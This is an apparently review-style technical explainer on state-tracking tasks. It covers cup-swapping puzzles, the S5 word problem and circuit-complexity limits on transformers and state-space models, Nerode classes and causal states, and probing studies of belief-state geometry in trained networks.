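# State-tracking tasks in which correct prediction requires latent state

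## State tracking and the concepts needed to analyse it

State tracking is the task of working out the final state of something from a description of its initial state and the changes made to it. Researchers use such tasks to study which neural networks can carry information correctly through a long input. The most common of these tasks resemble the shell game, in which a player follows an object hidden under one of several cups as the cups are shuffled.

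Five cups stand in a row at places 1 to 5, with a ball under the cup at place 2. Someone swaps the cups at places 1 and 3, then those at 2 and 5, then 3 and 4, then 5 and 1, and finally 4 and 2. The second swap moves the ball to place 5, and the fourth moves it to place 1. The other swaps don't move it, so it ends at place 1.

No sentence in the description states that the ball is at place 1. The answer depends on every swap that moved the ball, and one can't identify those swaps from their wording without knowing where the ball was at the time. For example, the final swap of places 4 and 2 doesn't affect the ball in the original sequence. If places 2 and 5 had not been swapped, the ball would have stayed at place 2 until that final swap, which would have moved it to place 4.

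The *state* is what one must know about the past to answer all future questions correctly. It is *latent* if it never appears in the text. If the questions are only about the ball, the state is the ball's position, a number from 1 to 5. If they can be about any of the cups, the state is the arrangement of all five, and there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible arrangements.

Task designers can easily make the latent state visible by accident. Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, audited a set of filmed cup games used to test models on video. In many clips the cups were transparent or looked different from one another, so a single frame revealed the answer. Google's Gemini-3-Pro scored 80% on the full set, but 31% on the 65 clips with three identical opaque cups and at least one swap, compared with 33% for guessing.

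### Why these tasks matter

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives the network a model of the world that the text describes. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Melanie Mitchell (2025) quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who says that a network trained to predict text accurately learns a world model because text is "a projection of the world". She contrasts his view with that of Subbarao Kambhampati and Yann LeCun, who credit the models' success to approximate retrieval from vast training data. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun still considers large language models a dead end and has left Meta to build what he calls world models at his own company. In *Evidence For (and Against) Emergent World Models in LLM* (2025),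 Mitchell concluded that strong evidence for abstract world models in language models was still missing, although there was some for networks trained on narrow domains such as Othello and chess.

Researchers have no agreed definition of a world model. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) points out that a trained network and a world model operate in different spaces, which makes it hard to say what it would mean for the network to have recovered the world model. The training objective doesn't settle whether a network has learned a world model either. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model trained to predict tokens can do nothing more than predict tokens. They accept that some limits follow from a network's design before any training, and cite complexity theory as a source of provable limits.

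The cup task is easier to analyse than stories because it has only five places and ten possible swaps, and each list of swaps has one correct answer. If the text ends with "the ball is now at place", a predictor can get the next word right for every list of swaps only if it has somehow computed where the ball is. We can prove this, and we can also prove results about which networks are able to do that computation. These proofs do not show that a language model understands stories, but they let us replace that vague question with one that can be answered.

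The task can still be difficult for current systems. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, Lee (2026) tested a 27-billion-parameter model on streams of rearrangements of five items. After only two rearrangements, it answered 3 of 100 cases correctly when it had to reply immediately and 96 of 100 when it wrote out intermediate steps. On documents in which five people swap rooms 1,000 times, three of ten models solved every document by written reasoning. There were only five documents of that length, so they are weak evidence for ranking individual models, but the gap between 3 and 96 in the first test is unlikely to be due to chance.

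### States, updates and the word problem

A *semiautomaton* is the barest description of a system that changes in steps. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, define it as a set of states Q, a set of input symbols Σ and a transition function δ that gives the next state from the current state and the current symbol:

q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t)

For the ball, Q is the set of five places and Σ is the set of ten swaps. If the symbol is "swap a and b", then δ maps a to b, b to a, and every other place to itself.

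A swap can be described without reference to any particular ball, as a rule that assigns a new place to each old one. Applying two such rules in succession gives a third. Together, the five swaps above send 1 to 2, 2 to 1, 3 to 5, 4 to 3 and 5 to 4. A rule like this, which puts exactly one cup in each place, is a *permutation*. Anyone who knows this permutation can tell where a ball that started under any of the cups ends up, without the list of swaps.

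A *monoid* is a set of updates with a way of composing them. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) writes it as a triple (M, ∘, 1), where M is the set, ∘ is the composition and 1 is an update that does nothing. Composing two members of M must give another member, and the composition must be associative, meaning that (a ∘ b) ∘ c equals a ∘ (b ∘ c). One can therefore compose the first three swaps and the last two separately, then combine the results. Any grouping works as long as the updates stay in order, and most of what follows about parallel computation depends on this property.

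If every update can be undone, the monoid is a *group*. A swap of two cups can be undone by making the same swap again. Sequences of swaps can produce all 120 permutations of five objects, and these permutations form the group S5. In program code, `x = x + 5` can be undone by subtracting 5, and exchanging the values of x and y can be undone by exchanging them again. But `x = 4` overwrites the old value of x, and no later update can recover that value if it wasn't stored elsewhere. Ordinary programs mix reversible and irreversible updates, so the theory needs monoids and not just groups.

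The *word problem* for a monoid is to compute the single update equivalent to a sequence of updates, or "word". Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, treat state tracking over a finite world as this problem. In their standard example, the task is to find where ball 5 ends up after a list of ball swaps. Solving the problem requires a correct answer for every sequence of every length, so a network that is correct up to 100 swaps but makes errors on longer sequences has not solved it.

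Their simplest example is a light switch. The updates are 0, which does nothing, and 1, which flips the switch, and composition is addition modulo 2. The word 0011 contains two flips, so it amounts to 0. This is the *parity* problem of determining whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Liu and Lee note that it is also the shell game with two cups. With two cups, only the number of swaps matters, but with three or more, their order matters too. For example, swapping places 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 moves a ball from place 1 to place 3, but making the same swaps in the opposite order moves it to place 2.

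An ordinary computer program can do all of this easily. Lee stores an arrangement of five items as an integer and uses a 120 × 120 table to compose any two permutations, so one look-up per event keeps the state exact. The integer fits in seven bits, so the S5 word problem requires little memory. It tests whether a system can apply many updates, each to the result of the previous ones.

Researchers pose the problem in several formats, and results do not always carry over from one to another. Merrill and colleagues ask for the running product after every symbol, which gives a network a lot of feedback in training. Liu and Lee's theorem concerns a yes-or-no version, whether all the objects are back where they started. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, object that language models are not trained to map a list of actions to a list of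 states, and they recast the task as program traces in which a print statement occasionally reveals a variable's value.

### How networks pass information along a sequence

A *recurrent neural network*, or RNN, keeps a list of numbers, the hidden vector h, and updates it at each symbol with the same function, h_t = g(h_{t−1}, u_t), where u_t encodes the symbol. An RNN is therefore a semiautomaton whose states are vectors. If g can reproduce the cups' transition function, the network can follow the ball through a sequence of any length. Long sequences are slow to process, however, because each step cannot begin until the previous one has finished.

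A *transformer*, the design behind most language models, has no such running update. It turns each token into a vector and passes all the vectors through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention scores positions for relevance (only the current and earlier ones in a model that predicts text), converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the vectors at those positions. A small network then processes each position separately. Within a layer, no position's computation depends on another's result, so the hardware can process thousands of tokens at once. But when each step depends on the previous one, the steps must happen in successive layers, so the fixed number of layers limits the length of the chain. Liu and colleagues observe that a transformer may process thousands of tokens with as few as six layers. It could imitate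 the RNN by making one swap per layer, but this would require as many layers as swaps.

A *state-space model*, or SSM, looks like a recurrent network, with the restriction that its update is linear: h_i = A_i h_{i−1} + B_i x_i, where x_i is the input vector and A_i and B_i are matrices. Start from h_0 = 0, write out three steps, and the result is

h_3 = B_3 x_3 + A_3 B_2 x_2 + A_3 A_2 B_1 x_1

Each term contains a product of matrices. Because matrix multiplication is associative, neighbouring blocks can be multiplied at the same time and then combined. This method, known as a parallel scan, needs about log n rounds for n symbols. In S4, an early model of this family, the matrix A is the same at every step. In Mamba, a widely used successor, A varies with the input but is diagonal, so it rescales each number in the hidden vector separately. In "The Illusion of State in State-Space Models",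 Merrill and colleagues proved that, because of these restrictions, such models lack much of the power that their recurrent form suggests.

Depth here means the length of the longest chain of operations in which each depends on the one before. In an RNN, depth grows in proportion to the length of the input, while in a transformer it is the same for a list of ten swaps as for a list of ten thousand.

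### Three classes of parallel computation

Theorists compare networks with Boolean circuits to prove what networks of limited depth cannot compute. A circuit is a set of gates, wired together without loops, that takes in bits and outputs a bit. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so handling inputs of any length requires a family of circuits, one for each length n. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) gives the definitions that most of this literature shares. In all three classes below, circuit size grows at most polynomially in n.

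**AC0** allows AND, OR and NOT gates, with any number of wires into an AND or OR gate, and requires that the depth stay constant as n grows. Deciding whether a list contains a swap of places 1 and 3 is in AC0, because a circuit can check every position at once and feed the results into one OR gate. Parity is not in AC0, and the proof doesn't depend on any conjecture.

**TC0** keeps the depth constant but adds gates that count, such as one that outputs 1 if at least k of its inputs are 1. Parity is in TC0. For every k, one gate tests whether the input has at least k ones. The input has exactly k ones if the test for k succeeds and the test for k + 1 fails, and a final OR gate checks whether this holds for any odd k. Longer inputs need a wider circuit, but the depth stays the same.

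**NC1** limits AND and OR gates to two inputs and lets the depth grow in proportion to log n. The S5 word problem is in NC1 because a circuit can compose the updates in neighbouring pairs, then compose the results in pairs, and so on until one permutation remains. For 1,000 swaps this takes ten rounds, and each composition needs only a small circuit of fixed size.

Every problem in AC0 is also in TC0, and every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the S5 word problem is *complete* for NC1, meaning that constant-depth AC0 circuits can translate any problem in NC1 into it. If TC0 circuits could track five cups, they could therefore solve every problem in NC1, and the two classes would be the same. Almost no one expects this, but no one has ruled it out. Merrill and colleagues note that no problem solvable in polynomial time has been proved to lie outside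 TC0, and Lee, writing in November 2026, still calls the difference between TC0 and NC1 a conjecture. The theorems that limit transformers and common state-space models work by placing them inside TC0, so the claim that these models cannot track five cups at every length depends on that conjecture.

### The order of the questions

The first step in analysing a new task is to count the states that a correct predictor must keep apart, called the Nerode classes of the task. The second is to determine how hard those states are to compute. This depends more on the algebra of the updates than on the number of states, and above all on whether the groups in that algebra are solvable, meaning built up in steps from groups in which order does not matter. The difficulty of the computation narrows down which architectures can solve the task at every length. Even when an architecture can express a solution,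 training may not find it. Merrill and colleagues found that transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more and more layers for longer sequences even on a 60-element group whose word problem lies in TC0. The last step is to check what a trained model has learned, using both its answers and its internal activations, because a random guess on a question about five swaps is correct one time in five.

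## Counting the states a correct predictor must tell apart

Suppose two lists of swaps both leave the ball at place 4. Whatever swaps come next, the ball ends up at the same place in both cases, so a predictor can treat the two lists alike without making a mistake. If one list leaves the ball at place 4 and another leaves it at place 5, a predictor that treats them alike will get at least one of them wrong. To find the fewest states a task requires, we group the input sequences that lead to the same correct predictions whatever input follows, and count the groups.

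### Nerode classes

Zhou (2024), in *Query Learning Bounds for Advice and Nominal Automata*, gives the standard definition for tasks with yes-or-no answers. Let L be a function that assigns 1 (yes) or 0 (no) to every finite string of symbols. Two strings x and y are equivalent if

L(xz) = L(yz) for every string z,

where xz means x followed by z, and z may be empty. A *Nerode class* is a set of strings that are all equivalent to one another and to no others. The definition works just as well when L has more than two values, such as the five places where a ball can be.

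The classes can serve as the states of a machine. If x and y are equivalent, so are xσ and yσ for any symbol σ, because following xσ with z is the same as following x with σz. The current class and the next symbol therefore determine the next class, as a semiautomaton requires. A *deterministic finite automaton* is a semiautomaton with finitely many states, a starting state and a list of the states in which the answer is yes. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a finite automaton can compute L if and only if L has finitely many classes, and the smallest such automaton has exactly one state per class. Some tasks, such as checking whether brackets match, have infinitely many classes, so no finite automaton can compute them.

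One starts by guessing which facts about the past matter, such as the ball's position. Any two prefixes that agree on those facts must lead to the same answer after every continuation. If they don't, the state needs more detail. When two prefixes disagree on those facts, at least one continuation must lead to different answers; otherwise the distinction is unnecessary, and one can merge the two cases.

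It is also possible to find the classes without a guess, by trying longer and longer continuations. Suppose the only question is whether the ball is at place 1, and the rules allow only swaps of neighbouring cups. With no further swaps, the answer separates place 1 from places 2 to 5. Swapping places 1 and 2 brings a ball from place 2 to place 1, but not a ball from places 3, 4 or 5, so continuations of one swap separate place 2 from those three. Two swaps are enough to separate place 3, and three swaps separate place 4 from place 5. The task has five classes even though it has only two answers. (The procedure can stop as soon as a round splits no group, because no later round will split one either.)

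### How much memory the classes require

Consider a device that reads the input once, from left to right, and keeps b bits of memory between symbols. Its memory has at most 2^b configurations. Suppose the task has N classes and N is greater than 2^b. Take one prefix from each class and run the device on each of them. There are more prefixes than configurations, so two of the prefixes, x and y, must leave the memory in the same configuration. This is the pigeonhole principle. Since x and y belong to different classes, some continuation z requires different answers for xz and yz. But the device reads z from the same configuration in both cases and gives the same answer, so one of its answers is wrong. A device that is always correct therefore needs 2^b ≥ N, or

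b ≥ log₂ N.

The same argument shows that no automaton can have fewer states than there are classes. Here are the results for three tasks:

| Task | What the state records | Classes | Minimum memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of a string of bits | Whether the number of 1s so far is odd | 2 | 1 bit |
| One ball among five cups | The ball's place | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| Five distinct objects | The full arrangement | 120 | 6.91 bits |

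For parity, two prefixes with the same parity get the same answer after every continuation, and two prefixes with different parities already have different answers. The same reasoning applies to the ball if the predictor must give its location.

A correct predictor must tell apart all 120 arrangements of five distinct objects, even if the only question is whether every object is back where it started. For any two different arrangements, a sequence of swaps that undoes one will not undo the other, so the correct answers after those swaps differ. If two of the five objects look identical and no question distinguishes them, there are only 60 distinguishable arrangements.

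A physical memory has a whole number of bits, so tracking one ball takes three bits and tracking the arrangement takes seven. Fractions of a bit matter when a device stores several states together. Three independent balls have 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 possible combinations of places, which fit in seven bits instead of the nine that three separate memories would use.

A device that also has a clock needs slightly less memory. Zhou studies automata that read a fixed second string alongside the input, so their rules can vary with position. Such automata must distinguish only between prefixes of the same length. An even and an odd number of swaps can never produce the same arrangement, so after a known number of swaps only 60 of the 120 arrangements are possible. The device therefore needs 5.91 bits, not counting the clock.

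The seven-bit bound applies to models that discard the text as they read it, such as recurrent networks and state-space models. It does not apply to transformers, which still have the whole list of swaps available when they answer. Seven bits is very little compared with the hundreds or thousands of numbers in a typical hidden vector, so when models that discard the text fail to track five cups, lack of memory is unlikely to be the reason.

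### Causal states

Most text is not fully predictable, so the best a predictor can do is give the right probability to each possible next symbol. In the late 1980s, James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced a version of the state for random sequences, called the *causal state*. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if every possible future has the same probability after both. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) later proved in *Computational Mechanics* that this version is optimal. The theory assumes that the statistics of the sequence don't change over time.

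The causal states, together with the probability of each symbol and transition, form what Crutchfield and his colleagues call an *ε-machine*. The current causal state and the next symbol together fix the next causal state, so an ε-machine is a semiautomaton with probabilities attached. Its *statistical complexity* is the entropy of its states:

C = −Σ P(s) log₂ P(s),

where P(s) is the long-run probability of state s. This is the average amount of information about the past that the state holds. If all N states are equally likely, C equals log₂ N, and otherwise it is smaller.

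Causal states are also the *minimal sufficient statistic* for predicting the future. A summary of the past is sufficient if it predicts the future as well as the entire past does. Causal states are sufficient because all the pasts in one state lead to the same prediction. They are minimal because no grouping of pasts that predicts equally well can mix pasts from different causal states (ignoring pasts with zero probability). A mixed group's prediction would be an average of different distributions, which is more uncertain than those distributions are on average, so the grouping would predict less well. Each group must therefore lie inside a single causal state, and anyone who knows the group can work out the causal state. Shalizi and Crutchfield conclude that no equally good predictor has a lower statistical complexity, and that any predictor that matches both the accuracy and the complexity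 uses the same states under different names.

These results concern predicting futures of every length. A predictor that only predicts the next three symbols can merge two pasts that give the same probabilities for those symbols and differ only on the fourth.

The number of states also depends on which sequences can occur. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, give an example with a hidden bit and two actions. One action resets the bit by a fair coin toss, the other leaves it unchanged, and each produces a noisy reading of the bit. If the actions can come in any order, readings can accumulate over long runs without resets and support infinitely many different estimates of the bit. Each estimate is a separate causal state. If the actions are instead chosen by a controller that never goes more than two actions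 without a reset, only finitely many estimates can arise, so the combined system has finitely many causal states.

### The Even Process

The *Even Process* is a random sequence of 0s and 1s in which every run of 1s between two 0s has even length. After each 0, and after each completed pair of 1s, a fair coin decides whether the next symbol is a 0 or the start of another pair of 1s. To predict the next symbol, one only needs to know whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even or odd, so there are two causal states:

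- In the even state, the next symbol is 0 with probability 1/2, and the state stays even. With probability 1/2 it is 1, and the state becomes odd.
- In the odd state, the next symbol is always 1, and the state becomes even.

Let p be the long-run probability of the even state. The process enters the odd state only from the even state, and does so half the time, so the odd state has probability p/2. The two must add up to 1, which gives 2/3 for the even state and 1/3 for the odd state. The statistical complexity is

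C = −(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) ≈ 0.918 bits.

A predictor that knows the state has one bit of uncertainty in the even state and none in the odd state. Its average uncertainty is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 2/3 bit per symbol, which is the *entropy rate* of the process and the lowest average any predictor can achieve.

Suppose a predictor sees only the last w symbols. If they include a 0, it can recover the state by counting the 1s since the last 0. If all w symbols are 1s, it can't tell whether the run began at the start of the window or earlier. Runs of 1s can have any length, so every finite window sometimes leaves the state uncertain. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* makes the same point by listing the patterns that never occur: 010, 01110, 0111110 and so on. The list is infinite, so no source whose probabilities depend on a fixed number of preceding symbols can generate the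 process.

For even w, we can calculate exactly how much limiting a predictor to a window of w symbols increases its average loss. From either starting state, producing w 1s requires the coin to come up the right way w/2 times, so the window contains only 1s with probability 2^(−w/2). Because this probability is the same for both starting states, seeing the 1s doesn't change how likely each starting state is. An even number of 1s also returns the process to its starting state, so the current state is still even with probability 2/3 and odd with probability 1/3. The next symbol is then 1 with probability 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1 = 2/3. This leaves an uncertainty of 0.918 bits, compared with an average of 0.667 for a predictor that knows the state. The difference of 0.252 bits arises only when the window contains no 0, so the average loss is 0.252 × 2^(−w/2) bits per symbol.

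| Window length | Chance that the window is all 1s | Average loss, bits per symbol |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.252 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.126 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 0.063 |
| 10 | 1/32 | 0.0079 |
| 20 | 1/1,024 | 0.00025 |

The loss never reaches zero, but it halves with every two symbols added to the window. Windows of odd length follow the same pattern, except that a window of all 1s makes the two states equally likely. An observer who starts in the middle of the sequence alternates between odds of 2 to 1 and even odds until the first 0 appears. These two conditions account for the two extra "transient" causal states in the diagram of the Even Process in *Way More Than the Sum of Their Parts* (2025).

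This kind of exponential decline is common. In *Exact Complexity*, Crutchfield, Ellison and Riechers (2013) studied processes in which an observer can pass through only finitely many such conditions. They found that, in the simplest case, the uncertainty at window length w is a sum of terms, each of which changes by a fixed factor with every additional symbol. They also defined the *excess entropy*, the total information that the past carries about the future, as the sum of the losses over all window lengths. For the Even Process this sum is 0.918 bits, and *Agentic Information Theory* (2025) gives the same value for both the process's excess entropy and its statistical complexity.

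Tracking a window can also take more memory than tracking the exact state. With a three-symbol window, a predictor must distinguish four cases: no 1s since the last 0, one 1, two 1s, and three or more. These have probabilities 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so their entropy is 1.92 bits. *Inferring Pattern and Disorder in Close-Packed Structures from X-ray Diffraction Studies* reports the same figure for its three-symbol approximation and 0.92 bits for the exact machine. The approximation stores about twice as much information as the exact machine but predicts less well.

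### What a predictor loses by ignoring the state

The apparent size of the loss depends on how predictions are scored. On the Even Process, a predictor that always guesses 1 is right two times out of three. A predictor that tracks the state is right every time in the odd state and half the time in the even state, which also comes to two out of three. Tracking the state therefore improves the probabilities the predictor assigns but not its share of correct guesses.

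The number of states and their entropy also don't determine the loss. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* compares the Even Process with the *golden mean process*, which never produces two 0s in a row and otherwise tosses a fair coin. Like the Even Process, it has two causal states with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, and hence the same statistical complexity and entropy rate. But here the last symbol reveals the state, so a window of one symbol loses nothing.

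Exact prediction can require much more memory than the gain in accuracy seems to justify. In the golden mean process, the state holds 0.918 bits on average, while the past carries only 0.252 bits of information about the future. In *Taxonomy of Prediction*, Jurgens and Crutchfield (2025) describe more extreme cases, such as sequences that look almost like coin tosses but have faint correlations over very long distances, which an optimal predictor must store. They note that processes generated by hidden Markov models typically have infinite statistical complexity, even when their excess entropy is finite. A predictor that ignored most of these processes' states might lose very little accuracy.

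In other tasks, ignoring even one symbol reduces a predictor to chance. In one such task, the input is a sequence of independent permutations of five objects, each equally likely to be any of the 120 elements of S5, and the predictor must give the final arrangement. If it sees every permutation except one, g, the answer is a ∘ g ∘ b, where b is the combined effect of the permutations before g and a is the combined effect of those after it. Since a and b can both be undone, each of the 120 possible values of g gives a different answer, and all 120 answers are equally likely. The best possible guess is therefore right one time in 120, about 0.8%. This accuracy is the same whether the predictor misses one permutation out of 100 or all of them.

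This difference arises because a 0 in the Even Process reveals the state and makes everything before it irrelevant, much as the assignment `x = 4` does for the value of x. A permutation never does this, because it preserves every difference between the arrangements that came before it. The number of states doesn't explain the difference. Parity has only two classes, like the Even Process, but if the bits are independent and fair, a predictor that misses one of them can do no better than a coin toss. Proving that exact prediction requires a state therefore doesn't establish how much accuracy a predictor loses by ignoring it, which depends on how quickly later symbols make the missing information irrelevant.

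It also depends on how the updates are chosen. In the original cup game, each update is one of ten swaps. If a predictor misses one random swap, the ball was at neither of the two places involved with probability 6/10, so the predictor can assume that the swap didn't move the ball and be right 60% of the time. If it misses m random swaps, its best possible accuracy is

1/5 + (4/5) × (1/2)^m.

Accuracy is 40% with two missed swaps and 22.5% with five, compared with 20% for a random guess. A model that reads 95 of 100 swaps correctly and ignores the other five will therefore score almost the same as one that ignores the whole list.

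## What the prediction target forces a network to compute, and what it need not represent

Suppose a network reads a long list of random swaps and must predict each swap from the ones before it. Each of the ten possible swaps has probability 1/10 whatever came earlier, so all pasts belong to a single causal state. A predictor can ignore its input and still reach the lowest possible loss, log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits per swap. Training on this target does nothing to make a network follow the ball, so if the network can't follow it afterwards, that is little evidence about what it could learn.

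Baltieri and colleagues argue that one should ask what a learned state is a state of before studying it. They distinguish models that predict an environment's observations from an agent's actions, models that predict the agent's actions from the observations, and models of the joint sequence. In the cup game, the person shuffling the cups is the agent and the ball's place is the observation. Predicting the shuffler's swaps requires only one state, while predicting the ball's place from the swaps requires five.

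### Targets that depend on the state

Merrill and colleagues used the most direct design, in which the network predicts the state after every swap. The input must not include the correct answers, because a network that could read the previous state would only have to apply one swap to it rather than carry out a long chain of dependent updates.

In another design, each sequence ends with a single question, such as where the ball is. If the network must also predict the swaps, the training signal from the answer is weak. Over 100 random swaps, the unavoidable loss is 332 bits. A network that guesses the ball's place adds only 2.32 bits, which puts its total loss 0.7% above the minimum. Designers can avoid this problem by scoring only the answer. The question also limits what the network must compute. If it is about one cup, the network doesn't need to compute the places of the other four.

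The program traces of Siems and colleagues fall between these designs. Each print statement shows only part of the state, because printing every variable would make the earlier part of the trace irrelevant.

Even partial reveals shorten the history needed for prediction. Suppose that after every k swaps, the text shows which cup is at one of the five places, chosen at random. To predict the next reveal, one can trace the cup at the place to be revealed back through the swaps to the most recent reveal that identified it. Each earlier reveal identifies that cup with probability 1/5, so the trace covers five gaps on average, or 5k swaps, however long the text is. A network can therefore do well when reveals are frequent and fail when they are sparse, as Siems and colleagues found for a transformer.

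### When the next symbol depends on less than the state

A target can depend on the state without distinguishing all its values. The *Random-Random-XOR process* produces bits in groups of three. The first two are fair coin tosses, and the third is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. A predictor that knows where the groups begin must tell apart five situations:

- It has seen no bits of the current group.
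- The first bit was 0.
- The first bit was 1.
- The first two bits were equal.
- The first two bits were different.

In the first three of the five states, the next bit is a fair coin toss, so the five states have only three distinct sets of next-symbol probabilities. A first bit of 0 and a first bit of 1 lead to the same prediction for the next bit but opposite predictions one step later.

In board games, too, different positions can allow the same legal moves. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* tested how trained models extrapolate to new tasks and found that they tended to group boards with the same legal next moves. The models often recovered enough of the board to work out those moves, but not the full board. A recurrent network that gave two such boards the same hidden state would make mistakes later in the game, but a transformer might not, because it can still read the earlier moves.

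### Computing a state without representing it

A transformer can access its whole input, so the memory bound doesn't force it to store the state. To always predict correctly, it must output the correct function of the state. When the question is where the ball is, the final vector must determine the ball's location, because the output layer computes the answer from that vector alone. The vectors at earlier positions don't have to determine it.

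*The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that, for some sequence distributions, there are next-token predictors whose final vector does not contain everything needed to predict the rest of the sequence. The same holds for networks trained to predict several tokens at once. In the Random-Random-XOR process, for example, a correct predictor can produce the same final vector whether the first bit is 0 or 1.

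A network can also compute nothing about the state until it is asked a question. For example, after the five swaps from the start of this report, 1–3, 2–5, 3–4, 5–1 and 4–2, it might be asked which cup is now at place 1. Working backwards, the swap 5–1 brought that cup from place 5, and the swap 2–5 had brought it there from place 2, so it is the cup with the ball. This calculation never produces the full arrangement, and a network that works this way need not store the ball's place after each swap.

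Alternatively, the network can store composed updates. The first two swaps together move a ball from place 2 to place 5, and the last three move a ball from place 5 to place 1. A network can compute these two permutations separately and combine them only at the end. The vector for the second permutation doesn't determine where the ball is, because that also depends on the first two swaps.

Finally, a network may store the state in a form that a linear probe can't read. A linear probe estimates a quantity as a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector, plus a constant. Suppose a network stores one bit as two numbers, each 0 or 1, which differ when the bit is 1 and match when it is 0. If all four combinations are equally common, neither number is correlated with the bit, and the best linear estimate is always 1/2. A small nonlinear network can recover the bit exactly. *Transformers Represent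 Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) cites a transformer with hand-set weights that predicts the Random-Random-XOR process perfectly without representing its states linearly.

*Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that a network's hidden vector can change in directions that its output layer ignores. A probe may therefore pick up information that has no effect on the current prediction.

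### Belief states in trained transformers

Training might still produce a readable state even though correct prediction doesn't require one. Shai and colleagues tested this with *hidden Markov models*, which move at random between a few hidden states and emit a symbol at each move. An observer who sees only the symbols usually can't identify the hidden state, but can calculate a probability for each one. These probabilities form the *belief state*. If η is the row of probabilities, the belief after seeing symbol x is

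η′ = η T^(x) / (η T^(x) **1**),

where each entry of the matrix T^(x) is the probability of emitting x while moving from one given state to another. The symbol **1** stands for a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Two pasts that lead to the same belief give the same probabilities to every future.

Their first process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. Each belief is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs an observer can reach form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next symbol, then recorded its final-layer vector of 64 numbers at every position. They used linear regression to map these vectors to the correct beliefs, and the mapped points reproduced the fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared on new data when they fitted the map to only 20% of the examples. When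 they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

Experiments on Mess3 can't show whether the network stores more than it needs to predict the next symbol. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains that one linear map converts beliefs about Mess3's hidden state into next-symbol probabilities, and another converts them back. Researchers therefore can't use a linear probe to tell which of the two the network represents.

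The Random-Random-XOR process is a better test because many of its belief states give the same next-symbol prediction. An observer who doesn't initially know where the groups begin can reach 36 such states. Shai and colleagues decoded these states from the network and measured the distances between them. These distances matched the distances between the correct beliefs with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit, and the distances between next-symbol predictions with an R² of 0.31. The network therefore kept distinctions that it didn't need to predict the next symbol. However, no single layer contained the full geometry, and the researchers recovered it only by joining the vectors from all layers.

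One possible reason is that the final layer specialises in predicting the next symbol while earlier layers hold information for later positions. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) built a transformer that handles these two jobs in separate streams. At 1.6 billion parameters, it matched a standard transformer's loss with 2.6 times fewer training tokens, which suggests that the two jobs interfere with each other in a standard transformer. However, the paper uses "state" to mean any information useful for later predictions.

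### Replications and stricter controls

*Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reports belief geometry in several kinds of recurrent network as well as in transformers. Some processes can be described more compactly by states that follow the rules of quantum theory, or a generalisation of it, instead of ordinary probability. For these processes, the networks' activations matched the more compact description.

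Balcells and colleagues looked for belief states in six open language models. They gave each model 20,000 random-looking letters generated by one of 40 hidden Markov models, none of which it had been trained on. They chose these processes because language models can predict them well. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear probes recovered the correct beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and process. For two of the four families of process, the probes recovered the beliefs more accurately than is possible from the next-symbol probabilities alone.

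Balcells and colleagues also changed the vectors at the last ten positions to encode a different belief. The models' predictions moved towards those that the new belief implied, while inserting a random belief had no such effect. This is evidence that the models use the encoded information. However, a belief includes the next-symbol probabilities, and those alone might explain the change. They leave open whether the rest of the belief affects predictions at later positions.

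*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) moves the test closer to ordinary language.

A teacher model generated text while the researchers steered it among eight hidden states arranged in a ring, and a student model was trained on the text alone. A linear map could recover the probabilities of the eight states from the student's activations, though less precisely than an ideal observer could calculate them. A control model trained on the same states without their ring structure scored only about 0.08 lower in R². The student's score therefore came mostly from recognising the current state rather than from learning how one state leads to the next.

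Even untrained networks can produce high probe scores. X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained two-layer transformers on processes with four hidden states and compared them with otherwise identical untrained networks. He also tried to decode the beliefs from only the last four symbols. The errors below are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which are zero when the decoded belief is exactly right.

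| How clearly symbols reveal the hidden state | R², trained network | Error, trained | Error, untrained | Error, last four symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.925 | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| Moderately | 0.849 | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Barely | 0.777 | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

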